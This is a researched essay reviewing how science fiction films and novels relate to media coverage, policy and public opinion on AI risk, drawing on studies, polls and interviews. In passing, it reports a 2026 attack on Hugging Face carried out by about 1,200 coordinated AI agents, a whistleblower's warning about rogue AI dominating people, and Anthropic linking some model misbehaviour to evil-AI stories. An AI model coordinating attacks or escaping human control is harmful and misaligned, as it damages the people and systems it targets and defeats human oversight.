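The share depends on how researchers define the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of six countries by the same three researchers, groups extinction with ordinary breakdowns under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category covered 20% of the American articles about AI's negative impacts, so quoting 20% as the share for existential risk would greatly overstate it. Within the category, right-leaning outlets focused on AI that might annihilate humankind, while left-leaning ones focused on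 unreliable products, such as a ChatGPT with easily broken guardrails.

Opinion writers in Sweden paid more attention to long-term danger. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI from the years up to October 2023. They judged that 31 were mainly about short-term risk, 11 about long-term risk and 32 about neither, so about a quarter of the pieces on risk focused on the long term. However, they classed any existential risk as long-term, which assumes that extinction is far off. Under this rule, a column predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone within three years would have counted as being about long-term risk.

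Bory and colleagues worry that talk of runaway machines is a distraction. In the 27-country sample, journalists wrote far more about discrimination and deception than about runaway machines. The count can't show how much more they would have written about those two problems if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Gloomy coverage of AI may also reflect journalists' general gloominess more than anything particular to AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract a one-sentence moral from each of 8,924 articles about AI by news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American articles were the most likely to teach caution. But North American journalists were even gloomier about other subjects, with 41% of those articles negative, compared with 33% of their articles about AI. In the other regions, no more than 15% of AI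 articles were negative.

When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. The adjustment may remove too much of that lead, since an article can be negative because it reports a real danger from AI. Still, North American journalists wrote more positively about AI than about their other subjects, which we would not expect if *The Terminator* had shaped their tone.

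These counts all end by October 2024, so they don't include coverage from 2026, when AI companies had more alarming incidents to report.

### The Terminator as an illustration

Some of the people who most dislike the Terminator are those who warn about AI. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. She recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that a Terminator appeared in every article about the institute's early work on AI risk. She was speaking from memory, and "every" is probably an exaggeration, but her account agrees with the Royal Society's impression.

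Javorsky objects that the Terminator makes people imagine a scheming, malevolent machine, when real AI systems have no malice. But the institute runs competitions for stories about good futures with AI because, she says, nobody can steer towards a future they have not imagined. The winning script in one contest it supported was about a murder that shakes a town where AI serves all the residents equally.

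In September 2026, after a week of warnings from people inside AI companies, the American broadcaster NPR ran a segment on films about killer AI, titled *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*. Scott Detrow, one of its presenters, cited *The Terminator* to argue against giving AI too much power, and mentioned the drones in Ukraine that AI increasingly controls. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, preferred *Ex Machina*, because viewers realise at the end that they never knew what the robot was thinking. The film reminded him of the attack on Hugging Face that July, in which, he said, about 1,200 AI agents had worked together.

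Detrow had also interviewed Jacob Coxon, an AI whistleblower, who said that a rogue AI could "utterly dominate us". This reminded Detrow of *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines conquered humanity long ago and most people have not noticed.

Neither journalist treated the films as forecasts. Detrow didn't think AI was close to seizing nuclear missiles, and Brumfiel wasn't sure that the world was heading for *The Terminator* "just yet". The warnings came first, and the journalists used the films to make sense of them. But the segment's purpose is to discuss the news through films, so we can't tell from it how many other journalists did the same that month.

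### WarGames and computer security

The best-documented case of a film affecting computer policy is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters, knew Ronald and Nancy Reagan from his parents' dinner parties and arranged for them to see it. In MEL Magazine's *How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, recalls the screening at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after the film's release. Nancy Reagan asked afterwards whether it could really happen. The president's doctor replied that he had done it himself, referring to the scene where the boy tricks a payphone with a ring pull.

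Four days later, according to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Reagan described the plot of *WarGames* to a room of officials and members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing was possible. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. On 17 September 1984, Reagan signed the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, a directive on protecting computers and communications, usually called NSDD-145. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction "directly influencing policy".

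There is good evidence for the screening and the directive, and Kaplan vouches for Reagan's question. It is less certain that the question led to the directive, because fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings came between the question and the signing. A CIA routing sheet attached to an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), documents part of that period. It records that a small working group first met on 29 August 1983, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The CIA official who filled in the sheet noted that the new draft also covered computers, which changed its scope significantly.

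Reagan had asked about computers, so the routing sheet fits Kaplan's account. It also fits the reason the drafters gave, which was that a six-year-old policy needed updating because computers had spread. They cited rapid advances in microelectronics and, in a fuller White House draft, the foreign states, terrorists and criminals who could exploit them. They didn't mention *WarGames*, but officials would be unlikely to cite a teen thriller in a presidential directive even if it had inspired them to write one.

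Specialists also knew the answer before Reagan asked. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned the Defense Department about intruders for years. He also advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*, and told them that outsiders could get into supposedly sealed military computers because staff left connections open so that they could work from home. Ware's warning reached the Pentagon a second time through the film and Reagan. The film probably sped up a policy that the government would have needed anyway. Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's nuclear policy, but that is a separate matter from computer security.

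The film may have had a more direct effect in Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal anti-hacking laws, and that people there described it as realistic.

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls it "the WarGames effect" when experts help make a frightening film so that people will act while they can still prevent the danger. He says that scientists who advised on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two asteroid films of 1998, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking asteroids seriously. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has the opposite problem with superintelligence, which people dismiss because it sounds like a film. One reason for the difference may be that Vessey's staff found out within a week whether hackers could enter military computers, but no general could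 have found out that quickly whether Skynet was possible.

### Mission: Impossible and Biden's order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) that day described how he had become interested in AI. He had listened to scientists explain what it could do for physics and weather forecasting, and at Camp David he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the first of the two films about the Entity. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

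Two days later, another Fortune article (2023) reported that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order and quoted the same remark from Reed as support. But Reed didn't say that the film had led to the order or anything in it, and his "if" leaves open whether Biden was already worried.

The dates are also evidence against a large effect. The film opened in July 2023, after Biden's administration had published principles for the use of AI in October 2022 and called the heads of leading AI companies to the White House in May 2023. The film may have made the subject more vivid or urgent for Biden, but the only evidence is one aide's remark, and aides like to give reporters good anecdotes. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

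### Terminators in the Pentagon and Skynet in Congress

American defence officials have used The Terminator to support different worries. Reynolds (2023) collected examples in an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", asking how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill and had AI. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster. Selva's question is a reason for caution, while Work's is a reason to build such weapons before a rival does.

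Reynolds argues that talk of Terminators distracts from the less cinematic ways armies already use AI, such as sorting data to choose targets. He may be right, but his quotations from officials don't show that talking this way makes them overlook anything. References to the film can also be about the present. Work was worried about current rivals, and Detrow brought up *The Terminator* to discuss drones that were already flying.

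Politicians also use the film in arguments that have little to do with superintelligence. In June 2025, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, objected to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and wrote that she would not vote for the development of Skynet. Her main argument was that the ban would take power from the states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July, after objections from state officials, child-safety campaigners, the music industry and others. There is no sign that the reference to Skynet decided the vote.

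Other officials mention science fiction to reject the comparison. In 2021 a US national commission on AI and security wrote that AI would not remain in "the realm of science fiction". John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general whom Reynolds also quotes, told Congress that people had to believe that military AI was real "and not just science fiction". When Senator Bernie Sanders warned in July 2025 that people might lose control of AI, he also insisted this was not science fiction. Speakers who say this expect the comparison to hurt them. Mentioning science fiction also makes their audience think of the films, which may be why headline writers keep returning to those films.

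A few striking quotations can't show how common this is. In *Useful tool, friendly assistant, governmental necessity, or transcendental force*, Barancová and Sileno propose a more systematic check that would sort a decade of European Union policy documents and debates by whether they contain strong or weak AI narratives.

### Saviour stories in company statements

The heads of AI companies tend to prefer the hopeful stories. On 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a fluent spoken conversation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her" on X. Scarlett Johansson, who voices Samantha in the film *Her*, said a week later that she had turned down Altman's request to voice the product and that one of its voices sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice and said it had hired a different actress before approaching Johansson.

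Altman's post shows that he wanted people to associate OpenAI's voice assistant with the film *Her*, though it doesn't prove that the company meant to copy Scarlett Johansson's voice. *Her* is a story about superintelligence, but Altman used it to introduce a voice assistant and drew on the companionship the film shows before Samantha, its AI character, leaves.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are also popular with technology executives. Elon Musk named SpaceX's floating landing platforms after spaceships in the series, and wrote in 2018 that he was a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks describes. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also recommended the novels. The society they depict is an odd model for a company, because Banks was a socialist and the Culture's citizens live without money. Executives can admire its abundance and benevolent AIs without explaining who would own the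 machines.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the title of his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". In the poem, people live in nature, free from work and watched over by machines. Readers still disagree about whether Brautigan meant it sincerely. Amodei's essay presents a saviour story as a prediction. He wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and might compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten.

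Amodei wrote that he had avoided talking about AI's benefits partly because it could look like propaganda, and that a "sci-fi" tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously. Near the end of the same essay, he still cites Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture beats a cruel empire at its own game. He uses it to argue that fairness and cooperation tend to win, not to recommend government by AI. His darker essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological youth. Anthropic has also blamed stories about evil AI for some of its models' misbehaviour.

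### The charge that danger sells

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks that science fiction imagery helps to sell AI whether it is hopeful or frightening. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that those who promise salvation and those who predict doom both help to market the technology by describing it as immensely powerful and bound to arrive. They also argue that talk of the far future distracts people from what companies are doing now to workers, artists and everyone whose data they collect.

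El Louadi (2025) makes a similar charge in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He calls existential risk an "ideological distraction" from technology companies' surveillance and control of computing power, and says a speculative financial bubble inflates the idea. He based that judgement on the record from 2023 to 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face.

Some evidence suggests that exciting stories about technology can bring in money. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a study of how British news media portray AI as an existential risk, cites research on the internet boom around 2000, when investors would fund almost any venture that declared a link to the internet. Horváthová argues that myths about a technology can raise a company's share price regardless of what the company can do.

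News coverage partly supports the charge, more clearly for the saviour stories than for the destroyer stories. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek and colleagues, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI from three leading American newspapers in the year before the generative AI boom. The articles dealt more with present uses than with speculative futures, and their tone was more positive when they quoted only developers or vendors. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023 and found them more critical than people had assumed. But the journalists often treated technological progress as inevitable, which is one of the assumptions that Bender and Hanna attack.

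The usual reply is that many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and university professor, who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. It also cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Some of those researchers worked for AI companies, and people with gloomier views may have been more likely to answer, but a marketing campaign is a poor explanation for so many such answers.

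Even the company heads don't all fit the charge. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI. He may have said this to prepare for starting a company, but the simpler explanation is that he believed it.

What a speaker asks for is a better clue to his motives than the film he mentions. If an executive says that AI could kill everyone and that his company should therefore build it first, the warning serves his business. The treaty proposal calls for governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, which would destroy the market that the warning supposedly promotes. But this test can mislead. In March 2023, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause and incorporated his own AI company, xAI. A pause would have given him time to catch up, although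 he has also said that he joined the race because it would go ahead without him.

Bender's charge is about why people tell these stories and who profits from them. A company can profit from a true warning, as smoke alarm makers do, and a professor with nothing to sell can be wrong. As AI systems grew more capable, it became harder to argue that companies' claims about how powerful the systems were were mostly advertising. The claim that companies gain from frightening stories would still be just as plausible if the machines were dangerous.

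## Surveys of audiences

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If such films distort public judgement, people who watch a lot of science fiction should think differently about AI from people who watch little. Researchers have found mostly small differences, and several of these are associated with enthusiasm for technology rather than fear of it.

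### How watching could change belief

Communication researchers have two main explanations of how fiction might change what someone believes. The older one is cultivation, which George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. A viewer sees the same kind of portrayal in hundreds of programmes by different writers, forgets most of the plots and absorbs the pattern. If someone asks her years later how likely a machine is to turn on its owners, she has no experience to draw on, so she thinks of fictional examples, and because they come to mind easily she judges the danger to be likely. Gerbner and Gross studied television as a whole, but later researchers turned to single genres because people who watch different genres see different portrayals.

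Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, and one film may be enough to produce it. The viewer's attention and feelings turn to the events on the screen, which leaves her little attention for objections, such as whether a military would really give Skynet control of its missiles. She comes away with beliefs that fit the plot. If she enjoyed the film, she may look for similar ones, and cultivation can then add to the effect. Knowing that the story is invented seems to offer little protection, because researchers have found little evidence that this knowledge makes people less absorbed.

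Under cultivation theory, the amount people watch should matter most, while under transportation theory, it should matter more how deeply the story absorbs them. Under both theories, the effect depends on what the stories show, so science fiction need not frighten people, and most of the fictional AIs that Osawa and colleagues scored were friendly. David Kirby, who described "the WarGames effect", thinks that even a menacing film can create enthusiasm by showing audiences a technology that works. *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film about virtual reality, made people want to develop the technology.

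### What science fiction viewers think of AI

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction shows and films, on a four-step scale from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. They also rated how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers reversed the scoring of the ban question and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

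Viewing made almost no difference. In March, each step up the viewing scale went with 0.04 points more support, after the researchers allowed for age, education, income, politics, religion, news habits and overall television viewing. That difference could be chance, and even if it were real, someone who watched nearly every day would be only 0.12 points more supportive than someone who hardly watched. Viewing also didn't predict how opinions changed by the autumn. Following technology news did, with support rising 0.10 points for each step. News stories at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a danger.

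An average close to zero can hide effects in opposite directions, and Brewer and colleagues found some sign of this. Among people who followed technology news regularly, their model predicted a score of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who rarely watched it. But among the fans, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about new technology with family, friends or colleagues and 2.65 for those who never did. The researchers suggest that frightening films make better conversation than friendly ones. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and all the combinations they tested explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in opinion.

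Respondents also said what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 respondents named the Terminator or Skynet. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as a catastrophe or as progress. Those who mentioned it supported AI about as much as everyone else.

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans that same spring where they got their information about AI. Almost as many named entertainment media (560) as the news (572). People who learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world.

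The odds of being optimistic about AI's future were 2.8 times as high among people who thought entertainment media portrayed AI realistically as among people who didn't. Nader and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 1.3 for believing that AI could take over the world, but this result is weak. By their counts, 24% of those who found the portrayals realistic believed this, compared with 19% of those who found them unrealistic. A gap of that size would occur by chance almost one time in five. The paper gives a much lower probability, perhaps because the test also included people with no view on realism. The researchers also did not adjust for age, sex or education, all of which were associated with optimism.

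The clearest link with fear comes from a survey about weapons. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked 1,000 Americans which of a list of Hollywood productions they had seen, including several about killer robots. People who had seen many of these were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they were asked about the films first, the researchers wrote on Good Authority. Carpenter and Young found no such effect in the population as a whole. Their results are compatible with the findings of Brewer and colleagues, because someone can support AI research and still not want a machine to decide whom to kill.

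People who watch more science fiction also tend to be more supportive of some very strange technologies. In February 2024, researchers used the survey firm Qualtrics to ask 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to computers and about terraforming (making other planets habitable). Each step up a four-level scale of viewing frequency was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading, on a scale from 0 to 4, so daily viewers were almost a full point above people who rarely watched. The total association for terraforming was about half as large (0.16), and nearly all of it came through absorption, which the researchers measured by asking how mentally and emotionally immersed people felt while watching. More absorbed viewers were also more likely to expect that people would develop both technologies.

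This apparent evidence for transportation relies on a flawed measure of absorption. The researchers gave a score of zero to everyone who watched less than a few times a month, so a person who sees one science fiction film a year and thinks about it for weeks counts as not absorbed at all. Supporting mind uploading is also very different from welcoming superintelligence, although both involve minds that run on computers.

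### Why the surveys cannot settle cause

People who love technology often choose science fiction, and this alone can make the films look influential. Suppose a survey covers 100 technology enthusiasts and 100 other people. Among the enthusiasts, 80 watch science fiction and 80 support AI, while among the others, 20 watch and 20 support it. Even if watching has no effect on anyone, 68% of viewers will support AI, compared with 32% of non-viewers. A researcher who didn't know who the enthusiasts were could easily attribute this 36-point gap to the films.

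The remedy is to compare enthusiasts with other enthusiasts. Statistical controls do this approximately, but only for traits that the researchers measured. The 2024 survey measured enthusiasm roughly, by asking how closely people followed news about science and technology. The link between viewing and support for mind uploading remained after controlling for this and for age, sex, income, politics and religion. But following the news was linked to support (0.42 points a step) even more strongly than viewing was, and many people love technology without reading about it. The researchers accept that attitudes could influence viewing as well as the reverse.

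Brewer and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their second round of questions by controlling for what each person had said in March. This made it less likely that an earlier enthusiasm for technology would look like an effect of films. The effect of following technology news remained, as did the two small combined effects involving science fiction, but they found no effect of viewing by itself.

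However, six months is a short time in which to look for cultivation. Someone who came to distrust AI after seeing *The Terminator* in 1984 would have distrusted it in both March and September 2020, so the comparison would show no change. Hardly anyone has avoided these films, as the 2016 figure from CBS News indicates, and if they had shifted everybody's opinion by the same amount, surveys comparing heavy and light viewers could not detect it. The surveys do count against the narrower claim that watching more science fiction makes people much more hostile to AI.

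### Which AI stories worried people before ChatGPT

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom on eight stories about AI, one for each hope and fear in Cave and Dihal's typology. Respondents rated their concern about each story and its likelihood on ten-point scales. The percentages for concern and likelihood count only the three scores nearest the relevant end of the scale. The last column gives the range across three age groups.

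| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely | Expected to feel it in their lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% | 52–58% |
| AI gives the military smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% | 30–37% |
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% | 33–40% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% | 20–23% |
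| AI medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% | 13–14% |
| People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% | 10–15% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% | 10–14% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% | 7–9% |

The story closest to superintelligence, in which computers become more powerful than people, worried almost half the respondents, but only about one in five expected to feel its effects personally. Some may have thought it would happen after their deaths, but we can't tell how many because likelihood and lifetime were separate questions with different scales. More people worried about being replaced by machines, and more expected to live to see it. Few thought people were likely to come to prefer the company of AI, but by 2026 Stuart Russell listed harmful attachments to chatbots among AI's existing harms.

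In the British survey, 622 people answered a question about how they would describe AI to a friend. Only 14 brought up fiction, and two named *The Terminator*. A quarter talked about robots, perhaps partly because of films, but robots are also used in factories.

Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Forty percent had learned about AI from films and television shows, compared with 45% from social media and 42% from television reports. When asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, about a third of Canadians gave a worried answer, as did around 30% of Australians, French people and Americans, 14% of respondents in South Korea, 11% in Nigeria and 9% in India. One American wrote that in science fiction, "It ALWAYS ends badly". The true differences between countries may be smaller, because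 online panels in Nigeria and India lean towards city dwellers and Indian respondents are known to give answers they think will please.

Almost a quarter of all respondents gave answers that the researchers classed as "futuristic". The category included anyone who called AI advanced, mentioned a robot or named Skynet, so the people in it didn't necessarily think AI was far away. South Koreans gave such answers most often (38%), and they often described AI as something already in their homes, checking the gas or the contents of the fridge.

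### When people expect superintelligence

Even before ChatGPT, Americans thought powerful AI might be near. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a survey that asked for the probability that machines would, within 10, 20 or 50 years, do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. In results from 2019 that Nader and colleagues cite, the public put the chance at 54% within ten years. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, but the result still counts against the view that films have taught the public to expect such machines only in the distant future.

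In a more recent American poll, 49% expected AI at the level of human experts within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll as *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, campaigns for limits on such systems, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. The 49% is the share of people who expect each development, whereas the earlier 54% is a probability.

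People's answers about superintelligence aren't always consistent. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 Americans how likely they thought various outcomes were, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) lists the results. Sixty-one percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, but 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people could no longer control it. At least 24% therefore thought both were likely. Many respondents probably used "somewhat likely" to mean "I can imagine it", which films may well help them do. If so, the 53% who thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity is a poor measure of how many people expect to die that way.

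### What Americans fear most in 2026

When pollsters list several dangers of AI, extinction usually ranks below more familiar ones. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October 2026 asked Americans which consequences of AI's growth were a "high risk". Hacking ranked first at 73%, followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and economic inequality (54%), while extinction ranked last at 33%, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

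In September, Public First asked 2,064 Americans about the same danger for Politico and found a figure close to the one-third above. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk, or 37% in all. A further 26% saw a moderate risk. The firm asked the same question in five other countries. In each of the six countries, between 55% and 65% of people chose one of these three answers, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report.

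More people worry about losing control of AI than about extinction. In a poll of 1,004 registered voters that spring, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, while 80% were that concerned about AI eroding trust in the news (Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

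The same person can fear both runaway AI and losing work to it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told a reporter in October that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, saying, "People relate to that". In the poll that prompted the interview, about eight in ten Americans thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). These figures show that fear of runaway AI has not replaced fear for jobs, though it could have reduced it.

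Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) finds that AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, tend to be more optimistic about AI than the general public. This gap alone can't show whether films, the news or fear of unemployment made the public more pessimistic, though someone who blames Hollywood could cite it. Experts may be optimistic partly because they chose to work on AI. That doesn't explain the superforecasters' optimism, but they may have thought harder about the question than the public has.

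Opinion has also moved too fast for cultivation, which works over decades of viewing, to be a good explanation. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025 (The Straits Times' *More than half of the US says AI likely to harm them*, 2026). Between the two polls, people had seen a lot of news about lost jobs and data centres. By September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

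The groups that worry most have changed as well. Younger people were more optimistic than older ones when Nader and colleagues surveyed them in 2020, but in the October 2026 poll 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Republicans were more hostile than Democrats in Brewer and colleagues' data, but Democrats are now the more hostile party. The questions differed between surveys, so the reversals may be smaller than they look. But if differences by age and party can reverse in six years, the weak link between science fiction and opinion in 2020 may have changed too.

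## Interviews with the public, scholars and AI researchers

When Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, brought up *The Terminator*, the danger that worried him most was a self-driving truck. A survey could record that he fears AI and had the film in mind, but not what he meant by mentioning it. Interviewers can ask people what they mean, and they have put such questions to students, members of the British public, scholars who study AI and people who build it.

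### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, for *Envisioning AI futures*. None studied a STEM subject or worked in IT. They interviewed half of the students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

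The interviewers asked each student to describe a bad and a good long-term future with AI and robots, whether or not it was likely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Most polls don't separate what people imagine from what they expect. Asking about each separately shows when someone vividly imagines a future she doesn't believe will happen.

The students found bad futures easy to imagine. One described a world in flames, a war between people and robots, a robot dictatorship and survivors in small settlements, then added that it was probably from a film whose title he had forgotten. Many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third of the students at some point gave a title instead of a description. When asked about a distant bad future, one student replied, "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to know the rest.

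The students described good futures in little detail. Some said that healthcare and education would be much better, or that people and robots would live together in harmony. Others started from gadgets they already knew, such as robot vacuum cleaners and voice-controlled homes, and imagined machines that would also cook and wash the dishes. Very few named a film, and those films were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which is about a society that works well. Some students had borrowed the pleasant opening scenes of a film, before the plot goes wrong.

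Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap, meaning that people find bad AI futures easier to describe than good ones. They think the students wanted good futures but had no plots to borrow for them. More than half of the students agreed that the bad future was easier to describe, and one gave the screenwriter's reason, that a world where everyone is happy has little drama.

The gap is clear in the answers, but its cause is less certain. The interviewers asked only about AI and robots, so we can't tell whether the same students would have found it easier to describe a good future for medicine or for Budapest. A disaster may be easier to describe than a good society, which needs thousands of arrangements to work, because a single uprising is enough for a story. The word "robots" in the question may also have brought the Terminator to mind. Osawa and colleagues found plenty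 of friendly machines in fiction, but there may be too few famous stories that show how people would live well with them.

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without a prompt. Eight said that it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another never watched science fiction but had picked up takeover plots from friends and internet jokes. Such second-hand exposure is another reason why surveys comparing heavy and light viewers may understate the effect of the stories.

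### Dangers placed centuries ahead

Most of the students did not take the films as predictions. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Students typically thought the stories contain some truth but are, in one student's words, "terribly amplified". One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but decided on reflection that nothing like them would happen. A few had come to like AI more because they found the films so unfairly negative.

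Many students who saw some truth in the films' disasters placed them typically 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter use the term temporal distancing for accepting that a fictional danger could be real but placing it so far ahead that it seems not to matter now. The good futures students described were mostly extensions of present conveniences. In Bory and colleagues' terms, the students told strong AI narratives about harm and weak AI narratives about benefit. Vicsek and Pinter worry that this pattern leaves out nearby harms such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, for which the students had no equally memorable story.

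They also cite psychological research suggesting that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem distant. That is a reasonable concern, but they did not check whether the students who gave the latest dates were also the least interested in regulating AI. The interview guide may also have affected the dates, since its questions covered the next 50 to 100 years, although many students went beyond that range.

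The students were predicting when a catastrophe would happen, not when superintelligence would arrive. Someone could expect highly capable machines within ten years, as the Americans in GovAI's survey tended to, and still put the uprising in the 2170s. But they would be assuming that people can live alongside extremely capable machines for over a century without losing control of them, which is a bold prediction, though it sounds cautious.

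Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real dangers from AI because they resemble film plots, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also complained. This fits how the students discounted anything that reminded them of a film, but the interviews can't confirm it. To test it, researchers would have to describe the same danger to two groups, in terms that recall *The Terminator* for only one of them.

### After ChatGPT

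Many students in the first round had used nothing more advanced than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and they didn't think it counted as AI. They had little except films to draw on. By the second round many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and several said they now relied less on science fiction. They talked more about misinformation, job losses and whether AI makes fair decisions. In 2021 and 2022 students had often assumed that no machine would match human creativity for the foreseeable future. Three years later hardly anyone assumed this, and some feared that AI was already taking over the arts.

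Students drew different conclusions from using AI. Some thought there might be some truth in the films, because ChatGPT could already hold a fluent conversation, while others felt that using it had shown how exaggerated the films were. Experience also did little to close the imagination gap, because students who started from the AI they knew tended to describe a future much like the present.

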